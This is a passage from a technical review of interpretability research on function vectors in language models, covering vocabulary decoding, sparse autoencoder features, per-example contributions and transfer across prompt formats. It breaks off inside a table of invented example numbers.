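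The French result fits this reading. The French vector's top tokens are nonsense, but the vector rebuilt from all tokens reaches 42.0%, almost as much as the original, while the one rebuilt from the top 100 reaches only 4.8%. The information that makes GPT-J translate must therefore be in the decoded distribution below the 100 most probable tokens.

### Why 100 tokens do better than 50,000 for capital cities

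For capital cities, the vector rebuilt from 100 tokens reaches 58.1%, while the one rebuilt from the whole vocabulary reaches 29.0%, even though it uses more information about the original vector.

Part of the gap could be chance. The standard deviations are 18.5 and 15.1 points, far larger than for most other tasks, and the one-standard-deviation ranges overlap slightly, between 39.6% and 44.1%. The quality of the match doesn't explain the gap, since the capital-city vector has the closest full-vocabulary match of the six.

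The size of the answer set is a better explanation. The dataset has only 197 countries, so a hundred tokens could cover a large share of the possible answers if most of them are capitals, as the top five are. A search that keeps only these tokens has to put all its probability on them, which makes the rebuilt vector a purer "name a capital" signal than the original distribution. GPT-J then only has to pick the capital of the country in the prompt. The antonym dataset is about twelve times as large, so a hundred words could not cover much of it.

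On this account, the capital-city vector works largely by promoting the right class of words. Promoting a class matters less for the plural vector, where 100 tokens recover about half of the accuracy, and does almost nothing for antonyms or French. A single mechanism for all function vectors would have to explain both the tasks where promoting a class helps and those where it barely does.

### The words that gain probability in a real run

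Decoding a vector shows its direct contribution to the output, while the changes in log-probability after injecting it show its total effect. Todd and colleagues compared the tokens whose log-probability rose most after injection with the tokens the vector decodes to.

| Query | Tokens with the largest gains | Gains of some of the decoded tokens |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa (capital) | "Pret" 4.7; "Cape", "Dur", "Johannes" and "Kimber" between 3.7 and 4.2 | London 1.3, Madrid 0.2 |
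| Syria (capital) | Damascus 4.9; Aleppo, Raqqa, "Dam" and "Tart" between 3.8 and 4.2 | London 2.2, Bangkok 1.3 |
| static (antonym) | evolving 4.0, flexible 3.8, "polymorph" 3.7, dynamic 3.7 | counterpart 0.4, destroy 0.2, lesser −0.3 |
| wolf (French) | "lou" 6.3; "Lou", "chau", "dé" and "ours" between 5.7 and 6.2 | "embr" 2.4, "è" 1.6, "masc" −0.6 |

For Syria, the vector raises the log-probability of Damascus by 4.9, which multiplies its probability by about 130. It raises the log-probability of London by only 2.2, which multiplies its probability by about 9, although London is on the decoded list and Damascus isn't in the list's top five.

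The capital-city vector seems to give capitals in general a modest lift, which agrees with the reconstruction result. But the largest gains also include Syrian cities that aren't capitals: Raqqa, Aleppo and presumably Tartus, which appears as "Tart". GPT-J seems to respond to the vector by retrieving cities in the named country and then ranking the capital highest.

For the other two tasks, the decoded tokens have almost nothing to do with the model's prediction. The probabilities of "counterpart" and "lesser" hardly change when the antonym vector acts on "static". In the French example, "masc" is less likely with the vector than without it, even though it is one of the vector's top tokens. The later layers must contribute far more to the prediction than the vector does directly.

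Todd and colleagues chose these few queries as illustrations, and a large gain doesn't make a token likely if its starting probability was tiny. Still, the gap between the two columns is so wide that other queries probably wouldn't close it.

### Could the vector be a word offset?

Older work on word embeddings found that some relations correspond to a constant shift. For example, adding the difference between "king" and "man" to "woman" gives a point near "queen". Todd and colleagues use cyclic tasks to argue that no constant shift $v$ can take each word exactly to its opposite. If $w$ is the embedding of "big" and $w'$ the embedding of "small", then $w + v = w'$ and $w' + v = w$ imply $v = 0$.

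In practice, word arithmetic only has to land closer to the right word than to any other. The argument survives this change as long as the query itself counts as a possible answer. Write $d = w' - w$ for the step from "big" to "small". The point $w + v$ is closer to $w'$ than to $w$ only if

$$|v - d|^2 < |v|^2, \quad \text{which means} \quad v \cdot d > \tfrac{1}{2}|d|^2$$

For the return trip, $w' + v$ must be closer to $w$ than to $w'$, which by the same steps requires

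$$-\,v \cdot d > \tfrac{1}{2}|d|^2$$

Adding the two conditions gives $0 > |d|^2$, which is impossible. The vector $v$ would have to point more than halfway towards both "small" and "big" at the same time.

The same reasoning covers longer cycles, such as the days of the week, where $v$ must satisfy one such condition for each of the seven steps. The steps form a closed loop, so they add up to zero, and adding the conditions again gives zero on one side and a positive number on the other. Todd and colleagues reach this result by adding the shift seven times to get back to the starting day. The nearest-word version doesn't need this repeated addition, which nobody does in an actual run.

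The argument fails if the query word can't be an answer, and tests of word analogies commonly exclude it from the candidates. If "small" is the nearest neighbour of "big" and "big" is the nearest neighbour of "small", a shift of zero would then give the right answer for both. This is plausible because opposites occur in similar sentences and tend to have similar embeddings.

GPT-J has no rule that excludes the query as an answer, and without the vector it often repeats the query. But a later component that suppresses words already in the prompt would have the same effect as such a rule. A constant shift followed by this suppression could handle antonyms in both directions. Later layers would still be computing something that depends on the query, so the cyclic argument shows that the vector alone can't produce the answer, but not that the later computation is complicated.

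The idea of a shift also fits the experiment only loosely. Todd and colleagues add the vector at the final colon, not at the query word, so the shift could act on the word's embedding only after attention heads had copied it to the end of the prompt.

### Tests on cyclic tasks

Todd and colleagues built two tasks to test cycles longer than two. The next-item task maps "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "December" to "January", and the previous-item task reverses every pair. Both datasets mix cyclic sequences (days, months and letters) with non-cyclic ones (numbers and Roman numerals). A single previous-item prompt might pair "Friday" with "Thursday", "six" with "five", "a" with "z", and "VII" with "VI", so the model has to infer "previous" across different kinds of sequence.

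With ten examples, GPT-J and the three sizes of Llama 2 did fairly well on both tasks, and better at giving the next item than the previous one. The vectors raised zero-shot accuracy well above the baseline in all four models. These scores combine cyclic and non-cyclic pairs, so they don't show how often a vector correctly links the end of a cycle to its start.

The evidence is seven sample queries on GPT-J, including "Sunday", "December" and "z". The next-item and previous-item vectors both gave the right answer to all seven. The most telling queries are those for which GPT-J already gives the next item without a vector. It answers "Monday" with "Tuesday" and "seven" with "eight", and the previous-item vector changes these answers to "Sunday" and "six". For "21", GPT-J on its own replies that it doesn't know, and the two vectors produce 22 and 20. Seven hand-picked queries can't establish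 a success rate, but a constant shift that doesn't suppress the query couldn't complete any full cycle.

### Decoding vectors in newer models

Nadaf repeated the decoding on six newer models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and got much less readable results. On average, between 0.3% and 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens matched a correct answer to the task, depending on the model. Vectors for past tenses, plurals and English–Spanish translation reached more than 90% accuracy but still decoded to fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". The only partial exception was the task of giving a word's first letter. Its vector decoded mostly to single characters in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but not to the right letters.

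Nadaf presents this as a replication of Todd and colleagues' finding, and both studies find that a vector's top tokens don't explain what it does. But the token lists differ, because the past-tense and plural vectors from GPT-J decode to past-tense verbs and plural nouns.

The difference probably comes from how Nadaf builds the vectors, by subtracting zero-shot states from few-shot states. Nadaf's zero-shot prompts name the task, as in "The plural of X is", which already primes the model to produce a plural. The subtraction removes that effect from the vector. Todd and colleagues subtract nothing, and their prompts don't name the task, so the heads have to supply the expected type of answer. The counting rule also contributes, because Nadaf's past-tense dataset has 90 verbs and any past-tense verb outside it counts as a miss. Whether a vector decodes to readable words therefore depends on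 how it is extracted as well as on the task.

To check whether the logit lens was misreading early layers, Nadaf trained a correction for each layer, a simplified version of the *tuned lens*. It multiplies each entry of a state by a learned factor and adds a learned constant, so that the result resembles the model's final state. This raised the average share of correct tokens only from 1.8% to 2.3%. But the correction can't mix entries together. If middle layers store the same information in rotated directions, it would leave most of the misreading uncorrected, and the full tuned lens, which uses a whole matrix, would be a better test.

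### Does the model's state contain the answer?

For each of 12 tasks on six models, Nadaf also compared steering accuracy with readability, the share of prompts on which the answer's first token was among the ten highest-ranked tokens in at least one layer. Both measures exceeded 10% in 58 of the 72 cases. Only steering accuracy did in ten cases, only readability did in three, and neither did in one. One of the widest gaps was for capital cities in the base Llama, where steering accuracy was 88.0% and readability was 5.6%.

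Nadaf concludes that the vectors act through directions that the output layer can't decode. The capital-city case casts doubt on this. The 5.6% is from layer 32, the model's last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own output. Even after injection, Nadaf found the answer's first token among the top ten on at most 7.8% of prompts in any layer, although the steered model went on to name the capital. If the 7.8% maximum covers the last layer, the test is missing answers that the model gives. The model may write another word first, or the test may check for a version of the token that the model doesn't use. Part of the gap between steering and readability would then be a measurement problem.

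As a final check, Nadaf trained a small neural network to predict the answer from the state. A second network of the same design was trained on shuffled answers to show how well a network could do without using the input. The first network recovered the answer in five of the ten unreadable cases. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, it had a word's first letter among its top ten guesses 91.2% of the time, compared with 8.1% for the logit lens.

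The other five cases remained unreadable, and Nadaf regards them as the strongest evidence that a vector can steer a model even when it can't be decoded. Three of the five are the task of naming an object's colour, on which the network trained on shuffled answers already scored between 88% and 99%, leaving almost no room for a real effect to show. Only the other two results, for first letters in the base Llama and synonyms in the instruction-tuned Mistral, reflect more than a limit of the test.

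### Reading the vector with sparse features

Vocabulary decoding can describe a vector only in terms of next tokens. A *sparse autoencoder* offers a different dictionary. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a long list of directions, called *features*, while using only a few of them at a time:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly it is active, and most of the $f_i$ are zero. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the passages of ordinary text that activate it most. A feature can therefore stand for something that isn't a word, such as "an opposite comes next".

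Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied this to the vectors behind few-shot prompts, chiefly in Gemma 1 2B, Google's 18-layer, two-billion-parameter model. They used the layer-average vector, which is the mean state at the arrow in prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small", taken at layer 12. Their results therefore apply to a vector that is closely related to the function vector but is not a sum of selected heads' outputs.

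Passing the vector straight through the autoencoder activated more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the rebuilt vector had a weaker effect than the original. Kharlapenko and colleagues attribute these problems partly to averaging, because the autoencoder was trained on single states and an average of many states is unlike its training data. The same objection applies to function vectors, which are averages and also sums across layers.

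They therefore developed *task vector cleaning*, which works as follows:

1. Take the feature strengths that the autoencoder assigns to the vector as a starting point.
2. Rebuild a vector from these strengths, add it to zero-shot prompts, and measure how badly the model predicts the right answers.
3. Adjust the strengths to reduce that error, with a penalty on their total size, which pushes unhelpful features to zero.
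4. Repeat until the number of active features stops changing.

The method removed 50–80% of the active features while keeping the vector's effect in two generations of Gemma and in Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. In some cases the cleaned vector worked better than the original.

In the reconstruction test, Todd and colleagues searched for a vector with the same decoded words as the function vector and then checked whether it worked. Kharlapenko and colleagues' cleaning method reverses this order, first searching for a sparse vector that works and then examining what it contains. The features they found are enough to make the model do the task, but the search rewards performance rather than resemblance to the original vector, so the cleaned vector may not describe how the original works.

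The features that remain in the cleaned vectors are much easier to interpret than the nonsense tokens. Some are *task-execution features*, which become active just before the model completes a task. The antonym feature, for example, is active on the word "and" in phrases like "hot and cold", before the second word appears. Another feature is active at the opening bracket in "joie de vivre (joy of life)", just before the English translation. In few-shot prompts, about 90% of these features' total activation is on the arrows, where Hendel and colleagues extracted their vectors.

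This may explain why some vectors decode so poorly. A direction that means "the opposite of the previous word comes next" doesn't correspond to any particular output word until the model combines it with the previous word, so decoding it directly through the output layer gives no sensible result.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also found that several translation tasks share a generic translation feature, and they infer that separate features encode the language. A similar division in GPT-J would explain why the French, German and Spanish vectors decode to such similar lists, but nobody has tested this on function vectors.

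To test whether the features cause the behaviour, they added single features to zero-shot prompts and measured how much the model's error fell on each task. Most features helped one task or a group of related ones, such as translation into English. The heatmap in the main text makes this look cleaner than it is, because it sets small effects to zero and leaves out weak features. When they subtracted features from full few-shot prompts, the effects were much less specific, and subtracting features unrelated to a task also substantially hurt performance.

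The same study identified *task-detection features*, which are active on the output tokens of each completed example, where function vector heads attend. The one for antonyms is active on the second half of "Short Term Target … Long Term Target". Removing the detection features reduced the activity of the matching execution features on most tasks, though the link was weak for naming a person's profession and for putting a verb in its "-ing" form. Often one task had several competing detection or execution features, so these vectors don't each reduce to a single feature.

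## How the heads combine the examples in a prompt

Todd and colleagues average each head's output over 100 prompts, so their function vector can't show how a model identifies the task from the ten examples in one prompt. The average could look the same whether the model uses all ten equally or relies mostly on two. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* therefore builds a separate vector for each prompt and splits it into contributions from the individual examples.

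The *per-prompt function vector* of a prompt $p$ is the sum of the selected heads' outputs at its last token, without any averaging:

$$v(p) = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} a_h(p)$$

Most of the experiments use 20 of the 208 heads in Gemma-2 2B, a much larger share than the roughly 2% that Todd and colleagues select. The prompts have three, five or ten examples.

To measure how well a vector works, the experimenters inject it into zero-shot prompts at a range of early layers and at strengths of up to 25 times its natural size, then keep the highest accuracy. Because this is a best-case score, it isn't comparable with Todd and colleagues' main accuracy figures, which come from injecting the vector at one layer and at its natural size.

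### Splitting the vector into examples

To isolate example $i$, the experimenters mask attention so that the last token can attend only to that example and to the new input. The same heads' outputs then add up to an example-level vector, $v_i(p)$. A prompt with five examples gives five such vectors, and the experimenters fit the full vector as a weighted sum of them:

$$v(p) \approx w_1 v_1(p) + w_2 v_2(p) + \dots + w_n v_n(p)$$

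The weights $w_1$ to $w_n$ must be the same for every prompt in a batch. The weighted sum is close to the full vector, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean identical directions). The mean $R^2$, the share of the variation in the full vector that the sum accounts for, is at least 0.875.

This may seem to follow directly from how attention works. Suppose that a head ignores the new input, and let $u_i$ be its output when it can attend only to example $i$. If the head puts a share $A_i$ of its attention on example $i$ in the full prompt, its output is

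$$A_1 u_1 + A_2 u_2 + \dots + A_n u_n$$

The weighted sum is therefore exact for one head and one prompt if masking changes nothing else. But the shares can differ across prompts and heads, while the fit uses one weight per position for all prompts and all 20 heads. A good fit means that these differences matter little.

Two control tests show that much of the good fit comes from a direction that all prompts for a task share, and that the rest comes from the particular examples in a prompt. When the experimenters scrambled the entries and signs of the example-level vectors, the fit almost disappeared. When they instead used example-level vectors from other prompts for the same task, the cosine similarity was often still 0.80–0.85 and the $R^2$ 0.70–0.80.

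The weighted sum also works as a function vector. For prompts with three or five examples, injecting it recovered most of the accuracy of the full vector. In a smaller check with 20-example prompts, two tasks, and the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma-2, the weighted sum reached between 82% and 112% of the full vector's accuracy. The 112% came from the case with the worst fit, an $R^2$ of 0.694, so a closer geometric match doesn't guarantee a more effective vector.

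### How earlier examples affect later ones

The close fit doesn't mean that each example contributes independently. The mask limits only what the last token can attend to. In an intact model, the tokens of the fifth example have already attended to the first four examples, so $v_5$ can contain information from all of them.

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, studied this exchange between examples in Gemma-2 2B on five tasks: copying, capitalising, past tenses, capital cities and athletes' sports. They treated the flow of information from earlier to later positions in the prompt as a network, and cut connections to see which ones the model needs.

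Their method depends on how a head divides its attention. Each earlier token $j$ has a *key* vector $k_j$, and the token that is attending has a *query vector* $q$, which is separate from the query in the prompt (called the new input in this section). The share of attention on token $j$ is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The keys and the query vector determine where the head attends, and the value vectors determine what it moves. To cut a connection, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys and values that the later position reads with ones from a prompt of random words in the same layout.

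They started with the simplest network in which the model could do the task. Each example's input feeds its own output, and every output and the new input feed the last token. With only these connections, the model kept at least 85% of its full accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on capitalising and capital cities. Adding connections from each example to the next brought all five tasks to at least 90% at ten examples. (Capitalising needed connections from each output to all later outputs.)

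The connections between examples are mostly in the lower half of the network, and the connections to the last token are mostly in the middle and upper layers. The model therefore seems to work in two stages. It first *contextualises* the examples, adding information from earlier ones to later ones, and then *aggregates* them at the last token. The ten highest-scoring function vector heads for each task mostly carry information from the example outputs to the last token, so they belong to the aggregation stage.

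Bakalova and colleagues also tested what the connections carry by feeding them information from altered prompts. Using examples from other prompts for the same task didn't hurt performance, so the specific words don't matter. Wrong pairs such as "France → London" broke four of the five tasks, so the last token needs information about the relation between input and output.

The exception was naming an athlete's sport. The model kept more than 90% of its accuracy when the examples paired athletes with the wrong sports, apparently because seeing athletes paired with any sports is enough to identify the task. Heads score low on the shuffled-label test for such a task, which may help explain why GPT-J's sport vector has little effect, though Bakalova and colleagues didn't test GPT-J.

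The connections between examples mostly carry information about the type of word. In the capital-city task, replacing the earlier outputs that fed into later ones reduced accuracy only when the replacements weren't capitals.

### Examples that fit more than one task

Contextualisation matters more when some examples are ambiguous. In a past-tense prompt, "put → put" fits both the past tense and plain copying, but "make → made" fits only the past tense. Bakalova and colleagues built prompts in which seven of the ten examples were ambiguous. The full model was still 95% accurate. The accuracy of the simplest network, which has no connections between examples, fell from 93% on ordinary past-tense prompts to 56%, mostly because the model copied the new input. A larger set of connections, including some through the separators between words, raised accuracy to 89.9%.

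The model's representations of the ambiguous examples could pick up from the clear ones that the task is the past tense, or its representations of the clear examples could change in response to the ambiguous ones. To test these possibilities, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the information the last token receives from each kind of example with information from prompts that contained only one kind.

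Replacing the keys and values of the ambiguous examples made little difference, but replacing those of the clear examples reduced accuracy drastically, even when the replacements came from prompts with only clear examples. The model therefore represents "make → made" differently when it follows ambiguous examples, and the answer depends on that difference. Because Bakalova and colleagues replaced keys and values together, the difference could affect how much attention the clear examples attract, what they contribute, or both.

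### Which examples get the most weight

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, which shares two authors with Bakalova and colleagues' study, takes up this question by comparing the intact model with a *blocked* run. In the blocked run, examples can't attend to one another or exchange information with the new input, but the last token can still attend to everything. The table shows the fitted weights for prompts with five examples, first for an ordinary task and then for an ambiguous one.

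| Weight of each example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities, blocked | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Capital cities, intact | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Chinese characters, blocked | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Chinese characters, intact | 0.18 | 0.46 | −0.05 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

In the blocked run on capital cities, the weights rise steadily towards the end of the prompt, so the most recent example counts most. In the intact run this bias disappears. The heads' attention also shifts towards earlier examples, but less than the weights do. With ten examples, evenly spread attention would be centred on position 5.5. Across the five ordinary tasks, the centre is between 5.9 and 6.1 in the blocked run and between 5.4 and 5.9 in the intact one. With three examples, the exchange moves attention slightly later on four of the five tasks, so it corrects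 the bias only in longer prompts.

The weights are only a rough guide to attention. One of them is negative, which an attention share can't be. The example-level vectors for a task also resemble one another, which makes it hard to estimate from the fit exactly how much each one contributes. The paper's list of weights probably contains a mistake, because two different cases (English–French in the blocked run and parks' countries in the intact one) have the same five weights.

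The Chinese task is to convert characters from the simplified script to the traditional one. The character 堂 is the same in both scripts, so the example "堂 → 堂" is ambiguous between conversion and copying. The example "卫 → 衛" is unambiguous because the character changes, which rules out copying. In the table, the second and fourth examples are unambiguous and the other three are ambiguous. The two unambiguous examples have 56% of the total weight in the blocked run and 73% in the intact one, compared with 40% if all five counted equally. In the blocked run, the recency bias still gives the ambiguous fifth example the largest single weight.

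Attention follows the same pattern on past-tense prompts with ten examples, three of them unambiguous. Those three received 61% of the attention on examples in the intact run and 32% in the blocked run, where an even split would give them 30%. In this case, nearly all of the preference therefore comes from the exchange between examples.

On other ambiguous prompts, the unambiguous examples receive extra attention even in the blocked run. To test whether their keys are responsible, the experimenters kept the last token's query vector fixed and gave ambiguous examples the keys of unambiguous ones from other prompts. The preference disappeared, and attention again depended mainly on position. The reverse replacement had a similar effect.

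The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect this preference. In a simplified one-layer model that must identify which of two tasks a prompt shows, every optimal solution that beats chance puts less attention on ambiguous examples than on unambiguous ones in the same prompt. The proof assumes idealised components, so it shows that the preference is useful, but not why Gemma learned it.

### Where the heads attend and what they carry

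The exchange between examples could improve the function vector by changing where the heads attend or by changing what they carry. To separate the two, the experimenters took the last token's query vector and the keys it compares from either the blocked or the intact run, and independently did the same for the values. Let $F(QK, V)$ be the best injection accuracy of the resulting vector, with 0 for blocked and 1 for intact. This gives four measurements:

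| | Blocked values | Intact values |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked queries and keys | $F(0,0)$ | $F(0,1)$ |
| Intact queries and keys | $F(1,0)$ | $F(1,1)$ |

The total gain from the exchange is $F(1,1) - F(0,0)$. To divide it, the experimenters use Shapley values, which average the effect of each change over both orders in which one could make the changes:

$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

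$$\phi_{V} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(0,1) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(1,0)\big]$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy is 40% when everything is blocked, 60% with only the queries and keys intact, 45% with only the values intact, and 70% with everything intact. Then $\phi_{QK}$ is the average of 20 and 25 points, or 22.5, and $\phi_V$ is the average of 5 and 10, or 7.5. The two add up to the full gain of 30 points.

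The experimenters ran this experiment on six Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models and counted an effect if it reached five points. Each combination below consists of one model, one task and one number of examples. The ambiguous prompts also come in two arrangements.

| Source of the gain | Ordinary prompts | Ambiguous prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys only | 25 | 93 |
| Values only | 5 | 3 |
| Both | 12 | 53 |
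| Neither reaches five points | 48 | 31 |
| Total | 90 | 180 |

On ambiguous prompts, changes in where the heads attend helped in 146 of 180 combinations, and changes in the values helped in 56, so the exchange improves the vector mainly by directing attention to informative examples. On ordinary prompts, the exchange often makes little difference, perhaps because every example already shows the task.

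The effect of the values is less predictable. In Gemma-2 9B, changes in the values helped in 22 of the 30 ambiguous combinations, but in the 27B version they helped in only 3. Sometimes they made the vector worse. The table doesn't distinguish these cases from negligible effects because it records only gains of at least five points.

Changing the values alters the vector's direction. With the queries and keys taken from the intact run, vectors built from blocked and intact values had cosine similarities between about 0.75 and 0.98. On ambiguous tasks, the intact values moved the vector closer to the average vector from prompts with only unambiguous examples, but this didn't reliably raise accuracy, and the paper doesn't settle why.

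The experimenters also tested what shapes the query vector at the last token. On most ambiguous tasks, replacing it with the query vector from a prompt with unrelated examples shifted attention towards the ambiguous examples and reduced accuracy. Using the query vector from a prompt with a different new input mainly reduced the total attention on the examples, and accuracy fell less. The exception was capitalising, where the new input mattered more. In a preliminary test, examples that repeated their inputs, or that reversed input and output, often produced query vectors that worked about as well as the originals. A rough indication of the kind of material in the prompt may therefore be enough for the last token to attend to the useful examples.

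### Prompts that require a lookup

In the tasks above, the last token needs to know the rule, not which example is most like the new input. Bakalova and colleagues tested this by taking the query vectors or keys from other prompts for the same task, and accuracy barely changed. Many theoretical models of in-context learning assume otherwise. A common one predicts the new output as

$$\hat{y}_{n+1} = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_{n+1})$$

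where $\eta$ is a constant and each example's output $y_i$ counts in proportion to how similar its input $x_i$ is to the new input.

Similarity between the examples and the new sentence matters more when the labels are arbitrary. If complaints are labelled "bar" and compliments "foo", knowing the rule "give a label" isn't enough, because the model has to find which examples resemble the new sentence. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B do this. They studied short sentences, mostly with two classes and up to twelve examples.

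In this account, each label in the prompt works like an entry in a lookup table. About 20 *writer heads* in the middle layers attend from the label back to its sentence and add the sentence's class to the label's residual stream. Later heads use this class in their keys and the label's identity in their values. About 90 *reader heads* in the upper layers then attend from the last token to the labels whose sentences match the new sentence, and copy those labels.

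Two replacement experiments in Qwen support the split between keys and values. Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus the log-probability of the wrong one. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, the values at the labels in layers 21–29 accounted for 86% of the effect on the margin. When they replaced one example's sentence with one of the opposite class, the margin fell by 2.87, and the keys at the labels in the same layers accounted for 2.35 of that drop.

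Disabling 20 reader heads lowered the margin by 0.74, while disabling 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Removing any single reader changed the margin by at most 0.09, so a method that scores heads one at a time, as Todd and colleagues' does, could miss much of this group.

Each reader also seems to put a fixed total amount of attention on the matching labels. One of the strongest put 0.18 of its attention on them when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine. Adding examples therefore divides the same attention among more labels rather than producing a stronger signal.

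The model also uses whether any label repeats, which no single example can show. Early heads detect whether a label has occurred before, and later heads combine this into a signal at the last token. If no label repeats, the reader heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy no particular label. Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two and 96% with six. Like the exchange that Bakalova and colleagues found, this signal depends on comparing examples before the last token attends to them.

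The reader heads favour recent labels, and about two dozen *brake heads* offset this by pushing against the last label. Disabling the brake heads raised Qwen's average margin by 1.39 but left it favouring whichever label came last. In Gemma, the exchange of information between examples reduces the recency bias by spreading attention more evenly. The two studies use different models and tasks, so it is unclear whether a single model uses both corrections.

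In Gao and Gao's circuit, two heads in layers 22 and 23 of Qwen write the new sentence's class at the last token, and Gao and Gao call this signal the same kind of object as a function vector. The comparison is doubtful because the signal depends on the new sentence, while a function vector has to work for any new input. Averaging over prompts with different new sentences would remove most of the signal. Gao and Gao also didn't test whether injecting the signal makes a model do the task without examples.

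The lookup account may instead help explain why GPT-J's sentiment vector has so little effect. If heads copy the label that matches the current review, averaging over many reviews would mix "positive" with "negative", and the vector does decode to both words. However, "positive" and "negative" have meanings, unlike "foo" and "bar". When Gao and Gao used meaningful words as labels, nearly half of the margin depended on the words' meaning rather than the examples, and that part came mostly from outside the circuit.

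## How far the vector depends on the prompts it came from

Todd and colleagues used the same question-and-answer layout for every prompt in a task, so their antonym vector could represent antonyms in general or only antonyms in that layout. To find out which, some researchers have injected one vector into many kinds of prompt, and others have extracted vectors for the same task from several kinds of prompt and compared them.

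### One source, many destinations

Todd and colleagues injected their GPT-J vectors into prompts in 20 other templates with different labels and line breaks, such as "Input:" and "Output:", "x:" and "f(x):", or an arrow between the two words. The table gives averages over the six main tasks.

| GPT-J, average accuracy | Shuffled-label prompts | Zero-shot prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 new templates, no vector | 32.3% | 6.2% |
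| 20 new templates, function vector | 76.2% | 40.0% |

In the new templates, the vector still makes GPT-J about six times as accurate on zero-shot prompts, but accuracy is 17 points below the 57.5% reached in the original template. The standard deviation rises from 1.7 points to 16.7, so the vector probably works much better in some templates than in others. Todd and colleagues describe the results as similar, which is fair for the size of the effect but understates the drop in accuracy.

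They also put a word into an ordinary sentence, added the antonym vector at the last token and at every token GPT-J then generated, and checked whether the correct antonym appeared within five tokens.

| Sentence to complete | GPT-J alone | With the antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
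| A longer sentence about looking x up in a dictionary | 2.7% | 46.0% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The last sentence is the hardest test because its wording calls for a synonym, yet adding the vector still produced an antonym about half the time. These figures are slightly inflated compared with the zero-shot results, because the answer could appear anywhere in five tokens and the vector was added at each of them.

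Adding the French vector repeatedly may also explain why GPT-J kept writing in French after completing the synonym sentence for "link" with "lien". Todd and colleagues infer that the vector had captured more than the one-word task in the examples.

All of these prompts present an English word and leave the answer open, and nearly all of the 20 templates end in a colon, like the original. Todd and colleagues used the vector in different prompts but always extracted it from the same template.

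### Several sources for the same concept

Opiełka and colleagues changed the source. They chose seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, translation, past tenses, plurals, the category a thing belongs to, and the effect of a cause. They wrote each concept in three formats:

- open-ended English prompts with five examples, much like those of Todd and colleagues
- the same kind of prompt in French or Spanish
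- English multiple-choice prompts with three examples, each with four lettered options and a letter in brackets as the answer

They ran 50 prompts for each combination, 1,050 in total, through Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B). They then built a function vector for each prompt from the heads with the highest AIE.

In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors built from five heads had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 when their prompts shared a format type. Vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts had a cosine similarity close to zero. An antonym vector from a multiple-choice prompt is therefore far more similar to a plural vector from a multiple-choice prompt than to an antonym vector from an open-ended one.

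The vectors may group by format because the model has to produce a letter in one format and a word in the other. Opiełka and colleagues therefore rewrote the multiple-choice prompts so that the answer was the word, but the vectors still grouped by format. The sum may also mix general heads with heads that matter only for multiple choice. They isolated three heads that rank in the top ten for all three formats. Within multiple-choice prompts, these heads' outputs grouped by concept, but their outputs for different formats were again nearly orthogonal.

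### What nearly orthogonal vectors can still share

Opiełka and colleagues argue that an abstract concept shared by both formats should show up in the cosine similarity, so its absence means that no such concept is linearly accessible in these vectors. The similarity figures don't establish that much. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a format part $F$ of length 3 and a task part $T$ of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and that the task part is identical in every format. Two vectors with the same format and different tasks then have the similarity

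$$\frac{|F|^2}{|F|^2 + |T|^2} = \frac{9}{10} = 0.90$$

and two vectors with the same task and different formats have the similarity

$$\frac{|T|^2}{|F|^2 + |T|^2} = \frac{1}{10} = 0.10$$

These invented lengths reproduce both findings, even though the task part never changes. Subtracting each format's average vector before the comparison would remove $F$ and show whether the remainders agree. If this picture is right, most of the vector's length comes from the format, which matters when a researcher injects the vector.

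### Choosing heads by similarity

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that do respond to the concept in the same way across formats. They used *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience that compares the pattern of similarities between responses with a pattern the researcher expects. For head $h$ and every pair of prompts $p_i$ and $p_j$, they computed

$$S_h(i,j) = \cos\big(a_h(p_i),\, a_h(p_j)\big)$$

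They compared this with a second matrix, $C$, in which $C(i,j)$ is 1 if the two prompts show the same concept, whatever their format, and 0 otherwise. The head's score is

$$\mathrm{RSA}_h = \rho(S_h, C)$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares orderings instead of raw values. The 1,050 prompts give 550,725 pairs. A head scores high if its outputs on same-concept prompts are more alike than its outputs on other pairs.

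The following example, with invented numbers, uses only four prompts: antonyms and plurals, each in open-ended (OE) and multiple-choice (MC) form.

| Pair of prompts | $C$ | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
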